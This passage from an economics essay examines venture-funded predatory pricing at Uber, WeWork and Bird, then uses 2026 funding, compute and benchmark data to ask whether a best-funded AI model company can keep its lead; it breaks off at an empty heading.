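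Uber never recovered its Chinese losses from riders there, but it valued its stake in Didi at about $8 billion at the end of 2018. It made a similar exchange in March 2018, when it sold its Southeast Asian business to Grab, the local leader. By then SoftBank owned shares in Uber, Didi and Grab, and the Los Angeles Times noted that Son could encourage them to merge their operations in some countries and save billions in subsidies. Son later claimed that the companies "among our family" had 90% of the ride-hailing market, according to *Only 'No. 1' companies will survive in AI era, says SoftBank CEO*. An investor with stakes in competing companies can profit by ending their price war, even if the best-funded one doesn't win. Telser similarly expected a rational incumbent to prefer buying a rival to fighting it.

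### Offices and scooters

WeWork signed long leases on office space, furnished it and sold short memberships to startups and freelancers. It opened next to competitors and undercut them. In one email, it offered a competitor's client a year of free office space in return for a two-year commitment. The owner of one rival, Blankspaces, said he had to cut his monthly desk rate from $550 to $450 and then to $350. When the founder of another, NextSpace, asked venture capitalists for money, they asked why they should invest in him instead of WeWork. He gave up competing in 2014.

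WeWork became the largest company in its industry, and investment banks told it that the stock market could value it at as much as $104 billion. In August 2019 it published its accounts to prepare to sell shares to the public. Investors saw the losses, and within weeks WeWork had abandoned the sale. SoftBank invested or lent more than $20 billion and lost most of it. WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023.

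WeWork's market share did not protect it, because anyone could rent an office and install desks, and members could leave when their short agreements ended. Growth did not make WeWork much cheaper to run, since each group of new members needed more space. Wansley and Weinstein believe that competition has returned to the industry. WeWork, the best-funded company, led the market for a few years, then lost its position without recovering the money it had spent.

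Bird, which rented out electric scooters, grew even faster. It raised four rounds between February and June 2018 and reached a valuation of $1 billion sooner than any company before it. It was operating in 120 cities fourteen months after its founding. It filled sidewalks with scooters so that customers would always find one nearby, and it accepted the cost of theft and damage.

But Lime, another startup with plenty of venture capital, was soon charging less than Bird. Uber and Lyft also entered the market, along with several smaller startups. Bird raised its price per minute from an initial 10–15 cents to 39 cents, and its growth slowed. The accounts it published before its 2021 listing showed a loss of $9.66 for every $10 of revenue. Bird never drove out its main competitors, so it couldn't recover its losses through higher prices, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2023.

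### How investors can profit when the company does not

Wansley and Weinstein argue that these outcomes were not failures for everyone. In what they call "venture predation," the last step is selling shares rather than recovering the losses, as in ordinary predatory pricing.

First, venture capitalists give a startup enough money to sell below cost. They have good reason to want fast growth. A typical fund lasts ten years, with five or six years between buying a startup's shares and selling them, and most of its profit usually comes from one or two companies that grow at least tenfold. Customers respond to a low price at once, whereas developing a better product takes time and may fail. The fund can survive the failure of most of its startups because it holds shares in many.

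Next, the startup uses low prices to take customers from rivals. As a private company, it does not have to publish its accounts, so competitors and their lenders cannot easily tell whether its prices come from subsidies or lower costs. A listed company would have to explain such losses every quarter.

Once the startup leads its market, the venture capitalists, and often the founders, sell shares to investors who expect it to raise prices later. The share price depends on what those buyers believe. Suppose the startup has spent $1 billion on subsidies, and the buyers think it has a one in five chance of becoming a monopoly worth $20 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. They will value it at $4 billion, and an early investor with a tenth of the shares can sell them for $400 million. If the true chance was one in fifty, the whole startup was worth only $400 million, less than it had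 spent, but the early investor still keeps the money from the sale.

Share sales at Uber, WeWork and Bird follow this pattern. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, put $9 million into Uber's first major round and made about $5.8 billion. It also sold WeWork shares for $315.5 million, about fifteen times what it had invested, before the company collapsed. WeWork's founder, Adam Neumann, took out $700 million through share sales and loans. Bird's founder, Travis VanderZanden, sold $44 million of shares in June 2018, while venture capitalists were still competing to invest.

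One objection Wansley and Weinstein answer is that rational investors would refuse to buy shares in a company that sells below cost, and that venture capitalists would foresee this and not fund it. They reply that a small chance of a monopoly can be worth a great deal, and that Uber might have recovered its losses if its managers had avoided scandals. This explains why investors would buy such shares once, but those who keep losing money should eventually pay less for them. Wansley and Weinstein partly concede this, saying that the low interest rates and abundant capital of the late 2010s may have made the strategy unusually attractive. They also note that the strategy is most likely to fail around the time a company first publishes its accounts, as WeWork's did.

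Another objection is that startups have innocent reasons to sell below cost. A ride-hailing app needs drivers to attract riders and riders to attract drivers, and subsidies can get both started. Wansley and Weinstein count low prices as predatory when a company aims them at particular rivals and keeps them up for years, as Uber did with Lyft's drivers. But a company can do both innocently, because any new entrant has to win customers from somebody. Kaplow's *Recoupment and Predatory Pricing Analysis* (2018) had already pointed out that a company promoting a new product also takes early losses and hopes to earn them back, so the hope of later profits does not distinguish promotion from predation.

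The three examples were chosen because they fit the theory, so they show that the strategy is possible but not how often it is profitable. In 1971, Roland Koller tried to measure predatory pricing by going through 123 federal cases, and found 26 in which the accuser had won and the trial record was detailed enough to study. He concluded that the defendant had attempted predation in seven of them and succeeded in four, once by eliminating a rival and three times through a merger or collusion. But Koller admitted that a price war that ends in a merger seldom reaches court, because both sides are satisfied. Court cases also miss companies such as WeWork, whose rivals simply closed.

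A fairer test would compare similar companies when only one raises a very large round. Dog walking offers one such pair. According to Fortune (2019), Wag wanted to raise $100 million in 2018 and took $300 million from SoftBank, which had also been talking to Wag's competitor Rover. SoftBank gave up its stake in Wag at the end of 2019. Rover later went public, and the investment firm Blackstone bought it in 2024 for about $2.3 billion. The larger round did not win Wag the market, though one pair cannot settle the question.

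### Money that no longer waits for engineers

On the Latent Space podcast, Casado said AI is different because a company that raises a large sum no longer has to "wait for engineering to catch up".

The histories of Uber and Amazon suggest that money alone was not enough in the past. Uber spent over $2.5 billion on self-driving cars, which would have removed the cost of drivers, but the money could not produce the technology in time, and Uber abandoned the project. Amazon, in Hoffman and Yeh's account, had to hire thousands of people to grow as it did.

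But companies that spent money on subsidies did not have to wait for engineers either. Uber could cut its fares as soon as a funding round closed. Bird bought its first scooters ready-made from Chinese manufacturers, and its valuation rose from $1 billion in May 2018 to $2 billion in June. These companies turned money into growth, and growth into more money, at least as quickly as a model company does, so the speed of the cycle is not enough to make a lead last.

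A more important difference is how costs grow. If Uber gives away $2 a ride, it spends $200 million on 100 million rides and $2 billion on a billion rides. A training run that costs $2 billion costs the same however many customers use the model, so the company with the most customers pays the least per customer. McGee's objection that the larger company loses more in a price war is therefore weaker when the spending goes into training, but it still applies when a model company charges customers less than the compute for their requests costs. Early investors in such a company could also sell their shares before anyone knew whether customers would pay the full price, so Wansley and Weinstein's argument could apply to it too.

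Unlike a discount, a better model also gives customers a reason to stay, but only until a rival catches up. If a $2 billion training run gives a company a ten-month lead, about as long as GPT-4's, the lead costs $200 million a month, and the company has to pay again when the lead ends. Uber faced similar recurring costs while it was matching Lyft's discounts.

Uber and Lyft were eventually able to spend less on incentives. Before its listing, Uber told investors that it would not need to spend as much on them if its competitors cut theirs. Both companies later charged more and still had a working service to sell. But if a model company cuts its training budget, its product becomes outdated within months unless its rivals cut back too. Even if the largest model companies all slowed down together, developers of open-weight models could catch up.

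## How concentrated is the money going into AI companies?

Venture funding data can test Casado's fourth claim, that one model company's funds come to exceed those of everyone who builds on its models. US startups raised $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, the latest available, according to the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2026), which compiles its figures with the data company PitchBook. The previous full-year record was $358.6 billion, in 2021. AI companies received 82.7% of the 2026 money, or about $427 billion.

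Startup funding slowed over the summer. US startups raised $98.4 billion from July to September, after $412.7 billion in the first half of the year. Crunchbase, another data company, counted $159 billion worldwide for the same three months, about a quarter less than in the spring. AI companies received $102 billion of it (64%), according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). That share was lower than in the previous two quarters but 14 percentage points higher than a year earlier.

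### Funding since 2021

The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) gives yearly figures for the United States. The table adds NVCA's later total for the first nine months of 2026. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Period | All startups | AI companies | AI share | All others | Estimated deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 358.6 | 121.2 | 34% | 237.4 | 19,699 |
| 2022 | 236.6 | 84.1 | 36% | 152.5 | 18,303 |
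| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 42% | 95.6 | 15,475 |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 54% | 99.4 | 15,407 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 65% | 110.2 | 16,348 |
| January–June 2026 | 412.7 | 355.9 | 86% | 56.8 | 9,646 |
| January–September 2026 | 515.8 | about 427 | 83% | about 89 | about 14,700 |

Funding for companies outside AI fell by 60% between 2021 and 2023 and has grown slowly since. At its pace in the first nine months of 2026, it would reach about $119 billion for the year, the most since 2022. AI's share of funding doubled after 2023 because investors put a great deal of new money into AI, not because they took money away from other startups.

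Most of the new money went to a few companies. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round and Anthropic raised about $95.6 billion in two. Elon Musk's model company xAI, which SpaceX has since absorbed, raised $20 billion, and the driverless-car company Waymo raised $16 billion. Together the four took about $254 billion, or 61% of all US venture money. The remaining $159 billion is almost exactly half of the 2025 total, so without these four companies the market would have looked much like the year before.

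OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $217.6 billion, which was 53% of all US venture money and 61% of the money that went to AI companies. Axios reported that the two took over 60% of all US venture dollars, but that figure is probably their share of AI funding. (Adding xAI and Waymo would also bring the share of all US venture money to 61%.) Crunchbase counted $510 billion in venture funding worldwide for the half-year (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*), and OpenAI and Anthropic received about 43% of it.

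OpenAI and Anthropic's share shrank as the year went on. CB Insights, another data company, counted $698.3 billion worldwide for the first nine months, of which $132 billion went to OpenAI and $95 billion to Anthropic, together about a third, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

Large rounds have reduced small rounds' share of funding, but not their dollar total. US rounds below $100 million fell from 43.8% of deal value in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026. They totaled about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026, so the annual rate has hardly changed. Worldwide data from CB Insights shows the same pattern. The average deal grew from $23 million in 2025 to $49.8 million in the first nine months of 2026, while the median deal grew only from $3 million to $3.4 million.

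### How the trackers count

These totals depend on what a data company treats as a venture round. For the third quarter of 2026, Crunchbase counted $159 billion worldwide and CB Insights $187.2 billion, while the accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion, as reported in Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). In the first quarter, KPMG's total was higher than CB Insights', at $330.9 billion in *Venture Pulse* (2026) compared with $286 billion in *State of Venture Q1'26* (2026). The rounds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo closed in that quarter came to $188.6 billion, which is 66% of the CB Insights total but 57% of KPMG's. The common claim that four deals took nearly two thirds of the world's venture money is therefore true only for some trackers.

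Individual deals explain part of the third-quarter gap between CB Insights and Crunchbase. CB Insights included $10 billion for OpenAI. Crunchbase's largest rounds were $5 billion each, for the data software company Databricks and the model developer Safe Superintelligence. CB Insights also counted $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club.

PitchBook and NVCA warned that many of the largest rounds pay out in stages or include money that investors had already promised. Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter included $15 billion of earlier commitments. Subtracting that $15 billion from both the round and the national total lowers the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic from 53% to 51%. The effect on a single company is larger, because it cannot spend money it has not yet received. The headline size of such a round therefore overstates how much a model company can use against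 its rivals in a given year.

PitchBook counts money from corporate investors like any other money. Rounds with at least one corporate investor made up 82.6% of US deal value in the first half of 2026, though only 21.1% of deals. The value figure includes the full size of each round, so the corporations' own contributions were smaller. Some of these investors also sell compute to the companies they invest in, an arrangement that Wang described. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a model company that has agreed to spend $8 billion on the chip maker's products. PitchBook would record $10 billion of funding. The model company would get $8 billion worth of compute but have only $2 billion to spend freely on salaries, advertising or discounts. Such funding is better evidence for Casado's first claim, that money buys capability, than for the idea that a company can outspend others on everything.

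PitchBook's funding totals include rounds that mix shares and loans, but it tracks pure loans separately. US startups borrowed $64.7 billion through 280 loans in the first half of 2026, compared with $70.4 billion through 1,119 loans in all of 2025. A $20 billion refinancing for SpaceX made up almost a third of the 2026 amount. Lending has therefore become concentrated too, and PitchBook linked the growth of the largest loans to the cost of building computing capacity.

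Venture figures also leave out companies that no longer need venture investors. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and none of that counts as venture funding. Google and Meta pay for their models largely out of profits from other businesses. Venture data therefore measures how concentrated funding is among startups, and a company that dominates venture funding may still have rivals with as much to spend.

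Finally, the label "AI company" is used loosely. Silicon Valley Bank's *State of the Markets* (2026) found that two in five companies that call themselves AI companies overstate their AI. PitchBook's list of highly valued startups labels the payments company Stripe, the defense company Anduril and the betting market Polymarket as AI. If investors had funded the same companies without the label, the AI share in the table would have risen less.

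### One company against the rest

No tracker publishes the total raised by companies that build on a particular model, so the closest available test is to compare OpenAI, which raised the most in 2026, with the other US AI companies. The table uses PitchBook and NVCA's AI totals, in billions of dollars.

| | January–June 2026 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI companies | 355.9 | about 427 |
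| OpenAI | 122 | 132 |
| Anthropic | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| All other AI companies | 138 | 199 |
| All others except xAI and Waymo | 102 | 163 |

OpenAI's round was smaller than the $138 billion raised in the first half of the year by all AI companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. It was larger than the $102 billion left after also excluding xAI and Waymo. Excluding those two is reasonable because xAI trains its own models and Waymo makes driverless cars. By the end of September, OpenAI was behind on both measures because it had added only $10 billion while other companies kept raising money. The $10 billion figure comes from CB Insights. If PitchBook did not count it, OpenAI's total would be $10 billion lower and the other companies' totals $10 billion higher.

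The round sizes fit PitchBook's data. PitchBook and NVCA report that the five largest first-quarter rounds totaled $195.6 billion, out of $267.2 billion for all US startups. The four rounds already named add up to $188.6 billion, leaving a plausible $7 billion for the fifth.

Using CB Insights alone avoids mixing sources, though its figures cover the whole world. By its count, AI companies raised $392 billion in the first half of 2026. Excluding OpenAI and Anthropic, the total was about $175 billion, well above OpenAI's $122 billion. In the third quarter, OpenAI raised $10 billion while all other AI companies raised $93 billion. OpenAI's lead over other companies came almost entirely from one round. In November it raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). That brings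 its total for the year to about $143 billion, still below the $163 billion in the table even if every other company raised nothing after September.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for US AI funding also falls, from about 2,000 for the first half of 2026 to about 1,500 for the first nine months. In the first half, OpenAI's 34% share contributed about 1,180 points, Anthropic's 27% about 720, and all other companies roughly 100. Venture funding arrives irregularly, so an index that covers one or two quarters mostly reflects which companies happened to close a round in that period. A lead in funding would need to last several years to count as entrenchment, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not been this far ahead for long. Two thirds of the $181.9 billion that PitchBook listed as OpenAI's total venture funding by June 2026 came from its 2026 round, and about three quarters of Anthropic's $124.3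 billion came from its two 2026 rounds. The next largest total on PitchBook's list of the most valuable startups was Waymo's $27.1 billion.

None of these comparisons tests Casado's claim exactly, because "all other AI companies" is a different group from the companies that build on one lab's models. It includes direct competitors such as Safe Superintelligence, which raised its $5 billion to develop models, and builders of data centers, which supply the model companies instead of buying from them. Data center companies and developers of leading models were the most common types among the eight startups that raised $3 billion or more in the third quarter, according to International Business Times. Many application companies also buy models from more than one supplier. A company that uses both OpenAI and Anthropic would be counted as a customer of each, so adding up the customers of every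 model company would count some application companies several times.

Without these companies, the group is much smaller than the $163 billion suggests. US startups across all industries raised a total of $51.4 billion in rounds below $100 million in the first half of 2026, less than half of what OpenAI raised. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was one of only seven US companies to raise a round of $1 billion or more in the second quarter, yet OpenAI's 2026 round was about 70 times the $1.7 billion Cognition had raised in its whole history. OpenAI very probably raised more in the first half of 2026 than all the startups that sell applications built on its models combined.

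But established software companies build on OpenAI's models too, not just startups, and they can pay for new products out of their revenue without appearing in any venture total. Casado spoke of the aggregate of companies on top of the model company, which should include them, so venture data cannot show whether any model company has passed that aggregate.

AI funding is less concentrated in China and Europe than in the United States. In China, three model companies took about 30% of AI funding in the first half of 2026, about half the share that two companies took in the United States. In Europe, the French model company Mistral raised more than any other startup in the third quarter, but its $3.5 billion was 11% of the $31.5 billion total, according to Kommersant.

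### The investors

Venture firms raise money from pension funds, endowments and other large investors, and a few firms now collect most of it. US venture funds raised $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026, and three firms took 48.1% of it: Andreessen Horowitz ($14.2 billion), Founders Fund ($10.6 billion) and Thrive Capital ($10 billion). In the first quarter, five firms took 73.1% of the total. Through September, funds of $500 million or more raised 78.1% of the new money but were only 6% of the funds that closed.

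The number of venture firms raising a first fund fell from 460 in 2021 to 146 in 2025, and 81 did so in the first nine months of 2026. PitchBook and NVCA said the number fell because institutions were getting too little cash back from earlier investments, so they stayed with managers they knew. PitchBook and NVCA expected the firms with the most uninvested money to gain power over prices.

Yet venture firms did not pay for the largest rounds. If Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive Capital had put everything they raised in the first half into OpenAI, they would have covered less than a third of its round. Asset managers, hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds, corporations and other investors from outside the venture industry took part in rounds worth $379.4 billion, 92% of all US deal value. In the same report, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan compared the largest investments to private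 infrastructure finance, with very large checks, long waiting times and a focus on access to compute. She contrasted them with the many small investments that some firms still make in young companies.

Application companies depend more on venture firms, so concentration among those firms affects them more. A company that can turn to many other investors has a better chance of surviving the kind of attack on its funding that Bolton and Scharfstein described. A large fund that owns shares in both model and application companies may also be reluctant to finance a price war between them, as with SoftBank and the ride-hailing companies.

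### Fewer deals, more new companies

Fewer startups seem to be getting money. CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) counted 51,720 deals worldwide in 2021 and 29,501 in 2025. *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), an article from the law firm Foley, reports that the count in the second quarter of 2026 was the lowest in over a decade. For the first nine months, Kommersant reported nearly 23,500 deals, 18.1% fewer than a year earlier.

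Late reporting may explain some of that last drop. A drop of 18.1% to 23,500 deals implies about 28,700 deals in the first nine months of 2025. CB Insights' annual report counted 29,501 for the whole year, which would leave only about 800 for the last three months, when startups raised $152 billion. CB Insights has therefore probably added thousands of 2025 deals since it published that report, and it will probably add to the 2026 count as well. Small rounds are the most likely to be reported late, so early data tends to make funding look more concentrated than it was.

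PitchBook recorded about 7,500 US deals in the first half of 2026, but estimates that there were 9,646 once missing deals are included. On that estimate, the United States was on course for more than 19,000 deals in 2026, about as many as in 2021 and 18% more than in 2025. Whether deal numbers appear to be falling therefore depends on the country and on how a tracker handles missing deals.

New companies have had little trouble raising their first money. An estimated 5,674 US companies raised a first venture round in the first half of 2026, a pace of more than 10,000 for the year. PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* recorded between 4,154 and 5,722 a year from 2021 to 2025. The earlier counts may omit deals that the 2026 estimate allows for, but that is unlikely to explain a doubling. PitchBook and NVCA pointed to coding tools, which make software cheaper to develop, and to models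 that founders can use without training their own, as reasons for the increase. Casado described the API business as a source of power over application companies, but it also helps explain why there are so many of them.

Companies founded since 2022 took half of the money invested worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to Crunchbase, and five of the eight companies that raised $3 billion or more were at most four years old. A record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each, up from 14 in the first quarter, and together they took about a third of the total. The $5 billion invested in Safe Superintelligence suggests that some investors think OpenAI and Anthropic can be caught, although a fund with stakes in many companies can profit from a long shot.

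Application companies have a harder time raising the later rounds that let them grow. Crossover investors, such as mutual funds and hedge funds that buy shares in private companies before they go public, took part in US rounds worth $325.1 billion in the first half of 2026, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. But they joined the fewest deals since 2019, and PitchBook and NVCA found that growing companies that once relied on them had suffered. PitchBook and NVCA's report on 2025 found that 41% of unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) had last raised money in 2022 or earlier. Many of them raised a lot in 2021, when investors were as eager as they were in 2026.

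## Does the best-funded company get the best model and keep the customers?

Casado's first two claims are that money quickly buys capability and that capability brings customers. Rival model companies are the clearest test of both, because they sell to the same buyers and anyone can compare their models.

### How money becomes a better model

Model companies spend money on staff, data and, above all, compute. The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of the bill, though accounts of AI costs usually focus on it. The research organization Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final runs. The rest went to smaller-scale experiments, generating synthetic training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

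Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before listing in Hong Kong. Final runs took about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending, or about 12% without its video models, and about 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. The ranges are wide because the cost of each run had to be estimated from the amount of computation, an assumed chip efficiency and a rental price.

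The leader spends most of its money learning what works, and a follower can often get that knowledge for much less by reading publications, hearing rumors, studying the leader's model, or finding out that something is possible. We would therefore expect followers to spend a larger share of their research budgets on final training runs. MiniMax may fit that prediction, but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

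Returns to compute also diminish. Under the scaling laws that Wang mentioned, each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the compute again. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) put the training cost of GPT-3 at $4 million to $5 million, GPT-4 at $60 million to $100 million, and GPT-4.5 at about $500 million. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives GPT-4 126 points and GPT-4.5 138. GPT-5 then scored 150 with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Grogan attributes this to giving a smaller base model extra training after its main run. Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again, so GPT-5 may be an exception.

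A smaller training run could win because methods have improved. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Over the same period, OpenAI's compute budget has roughly tripled each year, and the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year.

These figures give a rough estimate of how far ahead a company can get by outspending a rival. Tripling the budget while becoming six times more efficient gives a company 18 times as much effective compute. If that produces 14 points, and points rise with the logarithm of effective compute, then tripling the budget alone produces about 5 points. A company that spends three times as much as an equally skilled rival would therefore be less than five months ahead. The estimate assumes that OpenAI's whole compute budget grew at the same rate as its training compute, so it shows only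 the order of magnitude.

Under the same assumption, the gap between two companies depends on the ratio of their budgets, so the leader's advantage stays the same if both triple their spending. The ratio form of the contest function therefore fits this step better than the logit form, which depends on the difference between budgets.

### Compute and capability in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five large developers were using at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents. The table lists these estimates beside each company's best score on the capabilities index.

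| Company | Compute, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Best score by end of 2025 | Best score by end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 155.1 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 153.1 | 154.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 150.0 | 162.5 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 133.0 | 154.3 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 146.9 | 153.9 |

In 2025 the companies with the most compute also had the best models, except that Meta was last in capability and fourth in compute. But the compute estimates are uncertain. Google DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses.

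Anthropic broke the pattern in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the top score. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, well within the margin of error. OpenAI was the older company, had raised about $60 billion by the end of 2025, roughly twice as much as Anthropic, and had almost 1.5 times Anthropic's compute. By the rough estimate above, that much extra compute is worth a lead of about seven weeks, which a rival can erase by releasing its next model a little sooner. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two on the index and roughly tied. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee when Epoch tried them on its own work.

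Meta and xAI did worse than their spending would suggest. Based on its compute, Meta should have been less than 3 points behind OpenAI in July 2026, but it was more than 7 behind. xAI came within a point of the record with Grok 4 in July 2025, when the company was about two years old, so money did buy a fast start. A year later Grok 4.5 was almost 9 points behind Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Elon Musk said the next version, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK, but he predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. By then SpaceX had begun renting some of its data-center capacity to Anthropic and Google.

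Google's position shows that a ranking from a single date can mislead. Moonshot, a Chinese company not among the five in the table, scored 157.3 with Kimi K3 in July, ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as "the new #1". On Epoch's index, the lead passed between companies nine times between February 2024 and June 2026. Gemini 3 Pro held it for 23 days. OpenAI's longest run after GPT-4 lasted seven months, from April to November 2025. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, had counted 12 changes by the time the record reached 174.

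People who use the models may hardly notice which company is ahead. In the Arena ranking, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI (2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on a scale borrowed from chess. Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points, which means voters would prefer its answer about 53% of the time. Even against DeepSeek, 79 points behind, Anthropic would win only about 61% of votes. A large advantage on hard benchmarks may therefore win over few customers who use a model for everyday questions, though it could matter a great deal to a software company whose agents work for hours unsupervised.

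### Catching up

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones shows how long a lead lasts. The table lists four of the strongest open-weight models, each with the first closed model that scored at least as high on Epoch's index.

| Open-weight model | Release | Score | First closed model at that level | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1 month |
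| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

The delay between closed and open-weight models grew in 2025 and has since shrunk, but it is still longer than it was before. Stanford HAI also found that the gap between open and closed models almost closed in 2024 and then reopened. The delay is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed models in October 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month, and by early December it led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

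Followers manage this with far less money. MiniMax's research compute budget was about a thirty-fifth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. On the rough estimate above, an equally skilled company with that budget would be about 15 months behind. MiniMax's M2.5 model, released in February 2026, was about 10 months behind, although its score has a wide margin of error. Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, reached a score of 150 in July 2026, 11 months after OpenAI.

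One shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. Anthropic has an interest in attributing its rivals' progress to copying, but distillation would help explain how MiniMax did so well on its budget. Denain and Wu also noted that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, but gave this little weight because a model could pick up the habit from AI-written text on the web.

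Grogan based much of his argument on DeepSeek's reported training cost of less than $6 million, which he called a refutation of the idea that frontier models need billions. But that figure covers only a final run, not the experiments before it. At the ratios Denain and Wu found, the research compute for the whole project would have cost roughly $25 million to $60 million. That is still far less than OpenAI's $5 billion, partly because DeepSeek could learn from others.

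Prices fall even faster than followers catch up. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. But estimates vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites studies that found declines of about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark, 24-fold on another, and 10-fold to 1,000-fold in the price of tokens.

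If prices fall 13-fold a year, work that brings in $13 million today will bring in $1 million a year from now, unless customers use much more of it. A company that stops improving its model will soon be able to charge little for it. In 2025, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, and Epoch AI concluded that a company would find it hard to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability.

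So far, cheap followers have not stopped the leaders from growing. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* reported that the release of Kimi K3 alarmed some investors. Its writer had suggested in early 2025 that DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet everything on the leading labs, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much better models and greatly increased their revenue. After Kimi K3 came out, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz signed a public letter supporting open-weight models, and Axios thought most of them expected such models to increase demand for what they sell.

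### What could preserve a lead

If chips are scarce, a company that has already secured them can keep rivals from matching its spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment by the big cloud companies was not buying enough compute to meet demand. OpenAI presented its compute to investors as a big advantage over Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by the newsletter writer taekim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that his company was spending somewhat less than some of its rivals.

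OpenAI's advantage in compute spending has shrunk. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic could find the capacity partly because SpaceX, a rival, was willing to rent it out. Epoch AI also estimated that the leading labs probably don't control most of the world's AI compute, so a company with fast-growing revenue can bid for more of it.

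Chip scarcity may protect American companies better against Chinese ones, which face export controls on advanced chips. Epoch estimated that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's largest. Kimi K3's score suggests that the controls have slowed Chinese developers less than the difference in hardware might imply. But companies also need chips to serve customers, and OpenAI used about half its compute for that in 2025.

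Automated AI research could matter more. If a better model makes its developer's researchers more productive, the leader's next model improves faster than its rivals' models, and the lead grows without a larger budget. The value of OpenAI researchers' coding agent use was doubling about every month in October 2026, according to Epoch. Because spending on agents isn't the same as progress, Epoch's researchers proposed looking instead for an acceleration in the capabilities index. In simulations, they could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months.

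The record rose 11.5 points in the second half of 2026, from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, when the earlier trend would have added about 6. Part of the jump may come from a change Epoch made to the index's statistical method in early November. Even if the acceleration is real, it might not favor one company. Anthropic and OpenAI both use their own agents for research, and they were roughly tied at the end of the year's fastest stretch of progress. A runaway lead is more plausible if a company keeps its best model for its own researchers while rivals must work with weaker ones.

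Experience with a supplier's model, such as knowing where it fails and how to word its instructions, also gives customers a reason to stay. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, low early fees are worthwhile for the developer only if this experience is valuable enough. If it adds little, the developer charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave when a rival appears. Customers are also harder to keep when they can carry most of their experience over to another model.

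### Who has the customers

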